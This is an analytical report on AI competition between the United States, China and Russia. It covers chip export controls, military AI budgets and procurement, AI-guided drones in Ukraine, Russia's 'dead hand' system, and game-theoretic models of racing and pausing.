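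In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Chan treats Liang and Wu as exceptions and says most Chinese developers compete over efficiency, adoption and AI in physical products. He told Brookings that the Chinese are "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning they are convinced AI will transform the economy but are not fixed on AGI as a turning point in history. Five months later, jacquesthibs described Chinese companies as "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning they take AGI seriously but not superintelligence. The descriptions differ partly because Chan was speaking mainly of policymakers, and the companies may also have changed their minds.

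### How chip export controls work

American export controls limit how much computing power China can buy. Since October 2022, companies have needed a licence from the Commerce Department to sell China chips above a certain performance level. The rule also covers chips made abroad with American technology. Nvidia designs its chips in California but has them made in Taiwan, so without this provision the chips could go straight from Taiwan to China. Separate controls cover the machines used to make advanced chips. The Netherlands and Japan, which build many of these machines, have adopted similar restrictions.

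The official reason was to keep advanced chips from China's military. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had stated a broader aim a few weeks earlier, saying the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies. Some officials also hoped to stop China from reaching AGI first.

Each rule needed a threshold, and Nvidia kept designing chips that fell just below it:

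- **October 2022:** The first rule blocks Nvidia's best chips. Nvidia sells China versions with slower connections between chips.
- **October 2023:** A new rule covers those versions too. Nvidia designs the H20, which has much less processing power but fast memory, so it is better at running models than at training them.
- **April to August 2025:** The Trump administration stops sales of the H20, then allows them in return for 15 percent of the revenue.
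- **December 2025:** Trump agrees to let approved customers buy the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power, in return for 25 percent.
- **January 2026:** The Commerce Department sets conditions. An independent American laboratory must test the chips, and sales to China may not exceed half of the volume sold to American customers.

When Nvidia got permission to sell the H200 to China, Beijing responded by limiting imports of the chip to protect Chinese chipmakers. In August 2026 Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter still assumed no revenue from data centres in China, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA's AI Empire Crushes Q2 Estimates As Data Center Demand Soars*. Some chips may have arrived anyway, but Nvidia evidently did not expect enough sales to include.

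Chan told the House committee that the export controls have slowed Chinese developers by making large-scale computing harder to get. Chinese companies have still stayed within months of the frontier, and he lists several likely reasons, including smuggled chips, computers rented in other countries, distillation and more efficient models. Export controls do little to stop developers from making models more efficient. DeepSeek and others, for example, use designs that activate only part of a model for each word it processes, and Moonshot saves memory and computing power by storing a model's numbers less precisely.

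### What China has built instead

Nvidia had at least 90 percent of China's market for AI chips before 2023. By 2025 Chinese companies had 41 percent, and Huawei made about half of the Chinese chips sold. Chan reports that Huawei expects to produce 750,000 of its latest AI chips in 2026, and that its competitor Cambricon plans to deliver 500,000.

These chips are weaker than Nvidia's, so Huawei connects more of them in each system. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that a Huawei system with 384 chips had about 1.7 times the processing power of an Nvidia system with 72, but used about four times as much electricity. By that estimate, each Huawei chip had roughly a third of the processing power of an Nvidia chip, and the Huawei system used more than twice as much electricity for the same work. The extra electricity matters less in China, which has more spare generating capacity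 than the United States.

Manufacturing is the harder problem. Chinese factories cannot buy extreme ultraviolet machines, so they use older ones and print a single layer of a chip in several passes. Every pass has to line up with the others, so more chips fail and each working chip costs more. Chinese manufacturers hope to increase production of advanced chips fivefold within one to two years. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, but commercial use is probably years away.

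China's leadership is pressing AI companies to use domestic hardware, according to the *China Bulletin* (2026) from the USCC, a commission that advises Congress. Zhipu adapted its models to Huawei and Cambricon chips, and Sun writes that companies now practically have to adapt their models this way to win large public contracts.

Chan calls China's effort to build a self-sufficient chip industry "Manhattan Project-like". Beijing announced ambitious plans for semiconductors in 2014, before the American restrictions of Trump's first term and of 2022 and 2023, but he says those restrictions "kicked China's semiconductor efforts into high gear". If he is right, this is one of the clearest cases in the rivalry of one government responding to the other, which is the third test of an arms race. Edelman asks whether Xi would have found enough domestic support for such an expensive programme without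 the American measures, and says that we may never know.

### Whether China acts like a country in a sprint

Beijing has limited imports of H200 chips. If it believed that the first country to build superintelligence would dominate all others, and that this might happen within a few years, it would have strong reasons to buy every H200 it could get, because chips in 2026 would matter far more than a stronger chip industry in 2032. It would also have reasons to keep China's best models secret, but most leading Chinese models are free to download, and the State Council wants more of them to be open.

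China may have other reasons for limiting imports. Officials may fear that American chips can be secretly tracked or disabled, or that Washington will cut off supplies once Chinese companies depend on them. They may also expect a race for superintelligence to last decades, which would make it sensible to build a domestic chip industry first. The limits are therefore better evidence that China's leaders do not expect a decisive lead *soon* than that they would never want one.

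Likewise, if Washington were convinced that a few months' lead would bring lasting dominance, it would not let China buy a powerful chip in exchange for a quarter of the revenue.

CSIS describes the two countries as making different bets, with Americans expecting large gains from frontier models and China expecting earlier gains from cheaper models fitted to particular industries. This is a useful description of their intentions, but the results are less clear. The surveys it cites disagree about which country uses AI more:

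| Survey | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| SAS and Coleman Parkes (2024), organisations using generative AI | 83% | 65% |
| McKinsey (2025), organisations using AI | 56% (Greater China) | 57% (North America) |
| Microsoft (2025), working-age people using AI | 15.4% | 26.3% |

These figures give some support to Jeffrey Ding's view, reported by ChinaTalk, that China is worse at spreading technology than most people think. But China had about 2 million factory robots in operation in 2024, compared with 394,000 in the United States.

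China's strategy could also produce a compounding lead. Chan describes a loop in which factory robots collect data, developers use the data to build better robots, and factories buy more of them. CSIS suggests that early productivity gains could help pay for better models and more computing power. American strategists who watch only for AGI could miss this kind of lead. It would probably grow more slowly than a lead from recursive self-improvement, because someone has to build and install each robot.

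Beijing's view of AI is also changing. In 2025 the Chinese cyberspace regulator warned that AI might make sudden leaps in intelligence and compete with humanity for control, according to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026). Its September 2026 update added the possibility of self-improving AI, which is hypothetical for now, according to enikos.gr's *Κίνα*, citing The Guardian. That month China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called AI the main battleground of the rivalry with the United States. In November the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival.

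According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, says the *Qiushi* article contains the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Some readers see it as the journal's opinion rather than a change of policy. Either way, the article makes it harder to argue that China's leaders have never considered the possibility of runaway AI. A government that comes to believe in an intelligence explosion may become more cautious or may decide it has to reach one first, and the article does not call for slowing down.

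Most of the evidence still supports Chan's account of policy. Brian Tse, who runs the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, told AFP in September that Beijing treats AI as "something closer to electricity or the automobile", according to Gulf News' *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks*. He added that recent incidents and the automation of AI development had made AI's dangers a higher priority. Chan's description of a government with little interest in AGI was probably more accurate in 2025 than by the end of 2026.

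All these readings depend mainly on published documents, which Beijing writes partly to instruct its own officials and partly to impress foreigners. Outsiders do not know what Xi's advisers tell him about superintelligence, how much the armed forces and security services spend on AI, or how many smuggled chips are running in China. They have similar gaps in their knowledge of classified American programmes. A secret research group of a few hundred people could escape notice in either country. A Chinese project large enough to overtake the American companies would be harder to hide. China has around 10 percent of the world's computing power, so it would have to take chips from Alibaba, Tencent and other companies whose customers would notice the shortage.

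## Military AI in the United States, China and Russia

Armed forces can race over AI without any interest in superintelligence. They already use AI to sort surveillance images, plan operations and steer drones. The three tests of an arms race apply most directly to this kind of AI: whether each side plans against the other, builds up faster than normal, and responds to the other's moves.

### The American programme

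The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, issued its AI strategy as a memo on 9 January. In it Secretary Pete Hegseth described military AI as a lasting race in which "speed wins". He ordered seven "Pace-Setting Projects", including:

- **Swarm Forge:** Combat units and technology companies try out new ways of fighting with AI and against it.
- **Agent Network:** AI agents help commanders manage a battle, from planning the campaign to carrying out a strike.
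- **Ender's Foundry:** Developers build faster simulations to prepare for enemies that use AI.
- **Open Arsenal:** Engineers try to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years".
- **GenAI.mil:** Three million soldiers and civilian staff get access to leading commercial models.

Hegseth wants the armed forces to have new AI models within 30 days of public release. A board that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by law, and he lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers". He also wrote in the memo that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He does not explain whether "alignment" means making AI do what people intend or getting the department's offices to agree. Either way, he cites the race to justify accepting more risk, as critics of racing predicted officials would. The memo does not show that any unit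 has fielded an unsafe system as a result.

In April the department asked Congress for $102.5 billion for AI and autonomy in the 2027 fiscal year. The Department of War's *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) divides the money as follows:

| Item | Request | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for AI | $46.0 billion | Data centres at home and abroad, and portable ones for units in the field |
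| Drone purchases | $16.9 billion | Uncrewed aircraft, boats, submarines and ground vehicles |
| Defence against drones | $14.4 billion | Interceptors, and protection for more than 250 sites |
| Logistics | $13.5 billion | Moving and supplying drones under attack |
| Cooperation between drones | $4.5 billion | Software that lets drones work together |
| People | $4.3 billion | Operators, training and exercises |
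| AI-enabled deterrence | $2.4 billion | Classified |
| Pace-Setting Projects | $0.5 billion | Extra money for Hegseth's projects |

The five items for drones total $53.6 billion. That would rank among the world's ten largest military budgets, ahead of Ukraine's and Israel's, according to Ars Technica's *Pentagon wants $54B for drones, more than most nations’ military budgets* (2026).

The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group would manage the drone money. It replaced Replicator, a Biden-era programme to field thousands of cheap drones quickly, which struggled to meet its targets. The group received $225.9 million in 2026 (DroneXL, 2026), so the request would increase its budget more than 200-fold. That comparison exaggerates the change because the group had been a small testing office, the armed services bought drones from other budgets, and the department describes the new money as a multi-year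 investment.

Congress may also reject the funding. Most of the drone money, including all $102.5 billion in the table, depends on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass some budget bills by a simple majority. Breaking Defense (2026) called relying on it a bet. The request shows what the administration wants, so it is weaker evidence of a build-up than signed contracts or delivered drones.

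### China's "intelligentized" warfare

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, describes its modernisation in three stages. Mechanisation gave it modern vehicles and weapons. Informatisation connected them through networks and data. Intelligentisation, the newest stage, adds AI to analyse the data, speed up decisions and direct more precise attacks. China's 2019 defence white paper said intelligent warfare was on the horizon, and accused the United States of seeking absolute military superiority.

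Chinese doctrine treats an enemy's forces as a system held together by sensors, communications and command posts. The PLA would try to win by striking the system's critical points to paralyse it, and it wants AI partly to help find those points. Against the United States, such strikes could disable satellites and radio links so that ships and aircraft could not coordinate.

Thousands of procurement notices show how the PLA is trying to put this into practice. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China’s Military AI Wish List*, studied more than 9,000 public requests for AI-related goods and services from 2023 and 2024, or about 12 a day. The authors work at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The requests include:

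- Sensors and software to detect American ships and submarines.
- Tools to find and jam satellite signals.
- A system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.
- Programs that predict political events from news and social media.
- Tools to make deepfakes and to recognise them.

Several of the PLA's requests are for systems that advise commanders. Many armies want these, but the PLA may have an extra reason, because its leaders lack confidence in their officers' judgment. Such software could also mislead weak officers, who would be less able to tell when its advice was wrong.

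Most of the projects had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were experiments. Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons, but they could not see classified contracts. The notices also do not show whether a product worked or any unit adopted it. A comparable study of the Pentagon's public notices would also find thousands of projects, many of which would fail.

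Much of the technology comes from civilian companies. CSET also examined 2,857 notices of PLA contracts awarded to 1,560 organisations, according to Army Recognition's *How Civilian Tech Is Powering China's Army to Rival the US*. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* reports that vendors outside the traditional defence industry won 764 of the contracts, and that two-thirds of these vendors were founded after 2010. State-owned companies still lead military AI procurement overall.

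The PLA also uses Chinese language models. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick, describes requests for DeepSeek models to translate documents, analyse flight paths, control groups of uncrewed vehicles and support cyberattacks. Chinese military researchers have reportedly used OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train defence systems (Baptista, 2026, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*).

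McFaul and Bresnick conclude that better access to American chips would help the PLA, and they cite requests for them from PLA units. In May 2025, a military laboratory requested 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which the United States does not allow China to buy, to model how objects appear to radar and infrared sensors. An order that small is almost impossible to stop, so export controls are more likely to affect the PLA by slowing the civilian companies whose models it uses. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says the Chinese military cannot rely on American chips for security reasons, but he has an interest in selling them.

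In November 2026, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission also reported that the PLA was seeking Nvidia chips for AI weapons, according to AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026). This confirmation is only partly independent, because the commission cited CSET's analysis of the same kind of documents.

The Department of War's latest annual report on China, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), gives a more restrained assessment of Chinese weapons. China had advertised drones that used AI to navigate and coordinate, but people generally still had to program fixed targets in advance or fly the drones remotely. The department called the other advertised features modest or aspirational. It has little reason to play down Chinese strength, which makes this assessment more credible.

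It may already be out of date, since it mostly covers 2024. In 2026 the PLA held exercises in which AI recognised targets and assigned them to weapons, and China displayed an AI-assisted drone swarm called Atlas, according to the Syrian news agency SANA's summary of the commission's report. Chinese researchers still complain that they lack varied, realistic data for training drones to recognise what they see. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so it has little combat footage of its own.

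### Russia's ambitions in AI

Russia is counted in the supposed AI race in large part because of one remark by Vladimir Putin. On 1 September 2017, in a lesson broadcast to schools across the country, he told students in Yaroslavl that AI was the future of all humankind and that whoever led in it would rule the world. He also said it brought enormous opportunities and dangers that were hard to predict.

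People who quote Putin's remark usually leave out the rest of it. He went on to say that nobody should have a monopoly on AI, and that if Russia became the leader it would share its knowledge, as it did with nuclear technology. He did not name a rival or announce a programme. The remark shows that he considered AI a source of national power, but it is poor evidence that Russia had joined a race.

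Russia adopted a national AI strategy in October 2019 and revised it in February 2024. The revised strategy aims to increase the country's supercomputing power from 0.073 exaflops in 2022 to 1 exaflop in 2030. An exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second. One exaflop is equivalent to between 1,000 and 15,000 H100 chips, depending on how precise the calculations are. The American company xAI already had 100,000 of these chips in a single data centre in 2024.

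Sanctions make even this goal difficult. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Nvidia stopped selling it chips and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC stopped making chips that Russian companies had designed. Russia's own factories, including those in Zelenograd, the old Soviet centre for microelectronics, make far less advanced chips. In 2025 Russia finished a lithography machine that can print features of 350 nanometres, roughly the world standard of the mid-1990s. Some advanced chips still reach Russia through traders in other countries, but filling a large data centre with small smuggled batches is slow and expensive.

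Many of the people who could use the chips have left Russia. In December 2022 the minister for digital development said that about 100,000 IT specialists, around a tenth of the industry's workforce, had gone abroad that year, though most still worked for Russian companies. In 2024 the Dutch parent of Yandex, Russia's leading internet company, sold its Russian business. The parent, now called Nebius, rents out AI computing in Europe and the United States and employs some of the engineers who built Yandex's systems.

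Russia still has capable companies. The state-controlled bank Sberbank develops a family of models called GigaChat, and Yandex continues to develop its own under Russian owners. But in 2025 Yandex based its most capable model partly on Qwen, a free model from China's Alibaba. This cost much less than training a good model from scratch, but Yandex will find it hard to overtake Alibaba by building on its work. In November 2025 Putin said that Russia must not become dependent on foreign models, and ordered a national task force to oversee the development of Russian ones.

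China is also Russia's main source of electronics. It supplies 90 percent of the sanctioned technology Russia imports, according to the commission's report, which Gertz describes in *China speeding up U.S. subversion, global expansion, report warns*. The Pentagon's China report says that Chinese state-owned companies have provided semiconductors, radars and sensors for Russian weapons production, and that China has exported small engines for Russian military drones.

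In January 2025 the Kremlin published an order from Putin for the government and Sberbank to work more closely with China on AI. But the two countries have no formal alliance, and the Department of War thinks mutual distrust probably keeps them from working together on what each considers sensitive. Russia has been reluctant to share its aircraft engine technology with China. Advanced AI would be at least as sensitive, and Russia would have much less to offer in return.

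### AI-guided drones in Ukraine

Russia's weakness in frontier models has not kept its army from using AI. Both sides in Ukraine rely on small drones that a pilot steers by watching live video. Jamming often cuts the radio link, and so do hills and buildings when the drone flies low, usually just before it reaches its target. AI helps with this last part of the flight:

1. The pilot flies towards the enemy and selects a target on the screen.
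2. A small computer on the drone locks on to the target's image and follows it as it moves.
3. If the link fails, the drone steers itself over the last few hundred metres.

Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated in 2025 that such guidance raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10 to 20 percent to about 70 to 80 percent. At the midpoints of those ranges, a unit uses fewer than two drones per hit instead of about seven. The figures depend on Ukrainian accounts, and results vary with the weather, the target and the jamming. In July 2025, the company Auterion announced a Pentagon contract to send Ukraine 33,000 such guidance kits.

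Ukraine also used AI in its attack on Russian bomber bases on 1 June 2025. It had smuggled 117 drones into Russia in trucks. According to Ukraine's security service, people steered the drones over mobile phone networks, and AI could take over along a planned route if the signal failed. Some of the bombers the drones destroyed could carry nuclear weapons.

Ukraine's military intelligence service said in June 2025 that it had examined a new Russian attack drone, the V2U, which could search for and choose targets without a pilot. A drone with that ability may still often choose the wrong target. The V2U's computer used an Nvidia module on a Chinese circuit board. Ukraine has an interest in showing that Western parts reach Russia, but such modules are cheap civilian products used in robots and cameras around the world, so Russia can plausibly get them.

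Russian forces also found a way to avoid jamming without AI. From 2024 they widely used drones that unwind a thin optical fibre behind them and send video through it, so jammers cannot block the signal. Ukraine soon did the same. The fibre limits a drone's range and can snag, but it lets a person control the drone until impact.

Battlefield AI depends on different resources from frontier AI. AI-guided drones need a small model, a cheap chip, factories that can build them in huge numbers, and video from the front for training. By late 2024, a Ukrainian system had collected about 2 million hours of drone footage. Russia and Ukraine may have learned more about these weapons than countries with much better AI. This weakens the claim that leadership in AI research brings military superiority, at least for simple weapons. Frontier models could still matter more for planning operations, analysing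 intelligence or attacking computer networks.

### Russia's nuclear weapons and the "dead hand"

Russia has about 4,300 nuclear warheads in its military stockpile, several times as many as China. Russia does not need leading AI to destroy the United States, so any country that used AI to seek a decisive advantage would have to consider how Moscow might respond. Russia might, for example, automate more of its decision to retaliate, as the Soviet Union did during the Cold War.

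In the early 1980s, Soviet leaders feared that American missiles based in West Germany could kill them within minutes, before they could order a response. Their engineers built a system called Perimeter, known in the West as the "dead hand", which went into service in 1985. Former Soviet officers have described how it worked:

1. In a crisis, the leadership switched the system on.
2. Sensors watched for the light, radiation, tremors and pressure waves of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
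3. The system checked whether the communication links to the General Staff still worked.
4. If it detected explosions and the links were dead, authority to launch passed to a few officers in a deep bunker.
5. The officers could then fire command rockets, which would fly across the country and radio launch orders to the surviving missiles.

Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version and rejected it. The version they built still required a human decision, made by officers who would have lost contact with their superiors and might have only minutes to act.

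Perimeter may have made war less likely in one respect, because a leader who is sure of being able to retaliate can wait to find out whether a warning of attack is real. This mattered because warnings could be false, as in September 1983, when a Soviet satellite system reported American missiles that did not exist. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. But Perimeter could go wrong if an accident or a cyberattack cut communications while its sensors were faulty. And because the Soviet Union kept it secret, it could do little to deter an attack.

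The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service. In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, a former president, alluded to the "dead hand" in an online quarrel with Donald Trump, who then ordered two nuclear submarines to move closer to Russia.

Perimeter ran on 1980s computers. If the Russian government came to believe that American AI could find its mobile launchers or disable its command posts, it could automate more of its nuclear response without a frontier model. A machine-learning system might combine more kinds of evidence than Perimeter's sensors did, but nobody could train it on real nuclear attacks, because the only ones were in 1945. Russia was not part of the 2024 American and Chinese statement on human control over nuclear weapons.

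### How fast military spending is growing

Michael Wallace's threshold for an arms race is growth in military spending of more than 10 percent a year after inflation. China is below that threshold. According to the Pentagon's report, China's announced defence budget grew 5.2 percent after inflation in 2024, the same as the year before. The budget nearly doubled between 2013 and 2024, or about 6.5 percent growth a year. The department believes that China actually spent 32 to 63 percent more than it announced, but hidden spending affects the growth rate only if it grows faster or slower than the rest. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's own estimate of growth in 2024 is 7 percent.

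The American request for 2027 is far above Wallace's threshold. At $1.5 trillion, it is 42 percent larger than the 2026 budget, according to DroneXL. The Pentagon wants to increase research and development spending by 45 percent, from $144.9 billion to $210.4 billion, GovCIO Media reports. But $350 billion of the $1.5 trillion depends on reconciliation. If Congress refused that part, the remaining $1.15 trillion would be about 9 percent more than the 2026 budget before inflation, and the increase would fall below the threshold after adjusting for inflation. A single year's rise would also be weaker evidence than several in a row.

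Russian military spending grew by 38 percent in 2024, according to the Stockholm institute, but most of it pays for the war in Ukraine. Samuel Huntington's definition of an arms race covers only peacetime build-ups. This restriction makes sense because an army at war may spend far more each year to replace thousands of destroyed vehicles without becoming stronger.

Growth in spending on military AI would be a better measure, but no government publishes a reliable total. The total in the American budget request depends on what counts as AI. Counting only the software for drone cooperation, the classified deterrence programme and the Pace-Setting Projects gives $7.4 billion. Adding the data centres, the drones and everything needed to supply, operate or shoot down drones gives $102.5 billion, though some of those data centres will probably also handle routine office work.

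China does not publish its spending on weapons purchases or military research. Even if it did, the figures would not fully reflect what its military gains from AI, because a PLA unit can add a new ability by downloading a free DeepSeek model, which hardly changes the budget.

### The three pairs of powers

The American and Chinese armed forces plan against each other. The Pentagon says the PLA measures itself against the United States, which the PLA calls the "strong enemy", and expects to be able to win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. Hegseth's memo mentions only "adversaries", but when the Pentagon announced Replicator in 2023, it said it wanted thousands of cheap drones to offset China's advantage in numbers.

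Replicator was therefore a direct response to China. The PLA was also responding to the United States when it requested ways to find American ships and interfere with satellites, though more to long-standing American strengths than to any new AI programme. Other recent decisions have different causes. Hegseth wrote that progress in America's private sector was fuelling the race, which fits the model in which laboratories keep producing inventions that governments are afraid to ignore. The Pentagon justifies its new drone purchases with lessons from recent conflicts, and the PLA has quickly applied what it learned about drones from the war in Ukraine, so the two militaries could buy similar weapons because they studied the same war, without reacting to each other.

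On this evidence, the United States and China are close military rivals but do not yet meet all the conditions for an arms race in AI. China's published spending is growing at a near-normal rate, and most of the large American increase has been requested but not approved. If Congress approves it, China will have a strong reason to raise its own spending faster. China usually announces its defence budget in March, so an unusually large increase in 2027 or 2028 would be an early sign that it had done so.

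The evidence for an arms race between the United States and Russia is much stronger in nuclear weapons than in AI. When Putin presented new nuclear weapons in 2018, including the Poseidon torpedo, he called them a response to American missile defences. The Pentagon has requested another $17.5 billion for 2027 for Golden Dome, a planned missile shield, and Russia may respond again. Russia lacks the chips and money to match American AI programmes, and its drone forces mainly respond to Ukraine's. But AI could worsen the nuclear arms race if it helped the United States find Russian launchers or shoot down Russian missiles.

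China and Russia are not in an arms race with each other. They trade military technology, hold joint exercises and regard the United States as their main opponent. China is short of combat data, and its engineers may be able to learn from how Russian drones have performed in Ukraine. If Beijing asked for that data in exchange for chips, Russia would find it hard to refuse because it has few other suppliers.

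## Models of how rival states come to race

Two countries can end up racing even if both would rather not. For about a century, researchers have used mathematical models to work out when this happens. The models show which facts and beliefs the outcome depends on, but they leave out most of what governments do, and none can show whether the United States and China are racing now.

### Action and reaction

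Lewis Fry Richardson, an English physicist and Quaker, began writing equations for the causes of war while he served in an ambulance unit during the First World War. He saw an arms race as a process in which each country reacts to the other. If *x* and *y* are the two countries' levels of arms, then:

change in *x* per year = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

change in *y* per year = *lx* − *by* + *h*

The letters stand for three influences:

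- **Fear:** *k* and *l* measure how strongly each country responds to the other's arms.
- **Fatigue:** *a* and *b* measure how much the burden of a country's own arms holds it back.
- **Grievance:** *g* and *h* are positive if a country is dissatisfied with the other and negative if it is content.

The build-up levels off if *a* × *b* is greater than *k* × *l*. If *a* × *b* is smaller, a build-up that has started never stops. Grievances affect the level the two countries reach, but not whether the build-up levels off.

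Suppose each country adds $3 billion of arms a year for every $10 billion the other has, and cuts $4 billion for every $10 billion of its own. Each also adds $10 billion a year because of old grievances. Both countries' arms settle at $100 billion. If each instead adds $5 billion for every $10 billion the other has, their arms grow without limit.

Two countries that are content with each other can still race if they are frightened enough and already well armed. Richardson suspected that much of what people blamed on aggression was "really only defensiveness". This idea is close to the security dilemma that Jervis later described.

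Richardson tested his model on the defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary before 1914, and the lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* give his figures. He treated trade between the rival alliances as the opposite of arms, and calculated that trade and goodwill would have balanced combined budgets of about £195 million a year. Spending above that level would lead to further increases. In 1909 the four countries spent about £4 million more than this. The excess roughly doubled in each of the next four years, to about £10 million, £20 million, £44 million and £94 million.

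The fit is striking but depends on only four yearly changes. Richardson also added all the budgets together, so his test cannot show that one alliance was reacting to the other. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, points out that domestic pressures alone can produce the same kind of growth. Later researchers have found little evidence that military spending follows stable equations like Richardson's. India and Pakistan seemed to fit better than most between 1962 and 1997, but the pattern broke down around the time both became nuclear powers.

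Richardson also tried a version in which each country responds to the gap between its rival's arms and its own. He rejected it as inadequate because a build-up of that kind always settles, and so cannot explain why arms races happen. He wrote that his equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Game theory, which became a common way to study arms races during the Cold War, assumes that each side thinks before it acts, especially about what the other will do.

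### A worked example

This example is a deliberate simplification. Two equally capable countries each decide once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to race to superintelligence or to pause and make it safe. The rules are:

- Winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 0. A catastrophe costs both countries *C*.
- If either country races, there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe.
- A country that races alone wins, unless there is a catastrophe. Otherwise each has an even chance.

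These rules give each country the following average results:

| Choices | Result for the country | If *C* is 1 | If *C* is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| It races alone | 0.85 − 0.15*C* | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Both race | 0.425 − 0.15*C* | 0.275 | −0.325 |
| It pauses alone | −0.15*C* | −0.15 | −0.75 |

If the rival races, racing is always better by 0.425, because a country that pauses faces the same catastrophe and has no chance of winning. If the rival pauses, racing is better only if *C* is below about 2.33, which is when it gives more than 0.5.

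Below 2.33, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both paused. Above 2.33, the contest is a trust game, and a country that expects its rival to pause does best by pausing too. In effect, Katzke and Futerman argue that the dangers of racing put both countries above the threshold.

Even above the threshold, a country needs some confidence that its rival will also pause, though it needs less if a catastrophe would be worse. If *C* is 3, it should pause only if it thinks there is more than an 81 percent chance that the rival will do the same. If *C* is 5, it needs to be about 52 percent sure, and if *C* is 10, only 27 percent.

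The forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a nearly identical game but counts a mutual pause as zero. On that scale, a government that sees a 15 percent risk of catastrophe should keep to a mutual pause if it thinks the catastrophe would be more than about 5.7 times as bad as winning would be good. At a 10 percent risk, the threshold is nine times. The post uses this result to argue against the common claim that an agreement could work only if leaders thought disaster was more likely than not.

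The officials in Katzke and Futerman's example would have a *C* of zero and always race in this game, because they considered Chinese domination as bad as extinction. Two officials can therefore agree about the technical danger but disagree about racing if they differ on how bad losing would be.

### How competition reduces safety

Countries can also choose to be more or less careful, instead of simply racing or pausing. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model several teams competing to build the first powerful AI:

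1. Each team has a fixed ability at building AI.
2. It chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. More safety means slower work.
3. Its score is its ability minus its level of safety. The team with the highest score builds its AI first.
4. The winner's level of safety is the chance that its AI works as intended. Otherwise there is a disaster for everyone.

The model also includes enmity, which measures how much a team minds losing. It ranges from 0, where a team does not care who succeeds, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

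Armstrong and colleagues then ask what happens if each team chooses the safety level that is best for itself, given the others' choices. The table shows the chance of disaster their formulas give when the strongest possible team's lead over the weakest is twice what a team could gain by dropping all precautions.

| Teams | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows every team's |
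|---|---|---|---|
| Two, with enmity of 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two, with enmity of 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five, with enmity of 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More rivals usually raise the risk. A team that cuts its precautions bears the added danger only if it wins. With more rivals it is less likely to win, so it has less reason to keep its precautions.

**More enmity** raises the risk because a team that hates losing will accept more danger to avoid it.

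Surprisingly, knowing more about teams' abilities can increase the danger. A team that knows nothing about anyone's ability has no particular reason to take risks, but one that learns it is weak may take them to compensate. If everyone's ability is public, the leader can maintain only as much safety as its lead allows. With enmity at 1, a leader that is 0.2 ahead of its closest rival chooses a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80 percent chance of disaster.

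There are exceptions. If each team knows only its own ability, and ability matters much more than cutting corners, extra teams can reduce the risk because a weak team that cuts corners is less likely to win. If enmity is low and ability matters little, the race can be safer when all teams know one another's abilities than when each knows only its own.

The model gives some support to Leopold Aschenbrenner's view that a large lead leaves room for safety. It also shows how dangerous a lead of a few months could be if both sides knew about it. But the numbers depend heavily on the model's assumptions. One is that a disaster is never worse than losing to a hated rival, which makes the teams in the model more reckless than governments that fear extinction would be.

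### When a pause would hold

Roussel and colleagues drop that assumption. In their preprint of May 2026, two states each choose to race or pause, and a catastrophe can be much worse than defeat. Four variables determine the result:

- **The capability gap:** how far the frontrunner is ahead of the laggard.
- **The winner's advantage:** how much better it is to win than to lose safely. It ranges from zero, when losing is as good as winning, to 1, when the winner takes everything.
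- **The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence:** how bad a catastrophe would be compared with how good winning would be, like *C* in the worked example.
- **Technological uncertainty:** how unsure the states are about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence.

Depending on these variables, the states end up in one of four situations:

- **Harmony:** Both pause, because a catastrophe would cost so much that racing is not worth it.
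- **Preemption:** Both race, because each fears the other's victory more than a catastrophe.
- **Trust:** Both will pause if each expects the other to, and race if not.
- **Subversion:** The frontrunner pauses, and the laggard races to overtake it.

Harmony cannot occur in the worked example, because a country that pauses alone has no chance of winning. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a country that pauses alone might still win, and its AI would then be safe. Pausing alone can therefore prevent a catastrophe, so a state that fears one enough will pause whatever its rival does.

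The next table applies their formulas to a winner-take-all contest with little technological uncertainty. For scale, a state that races while its rival pauses gains 0.15 on the frontrunner's lead.

| Frontrunner's lead | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | *C* below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | *C* below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
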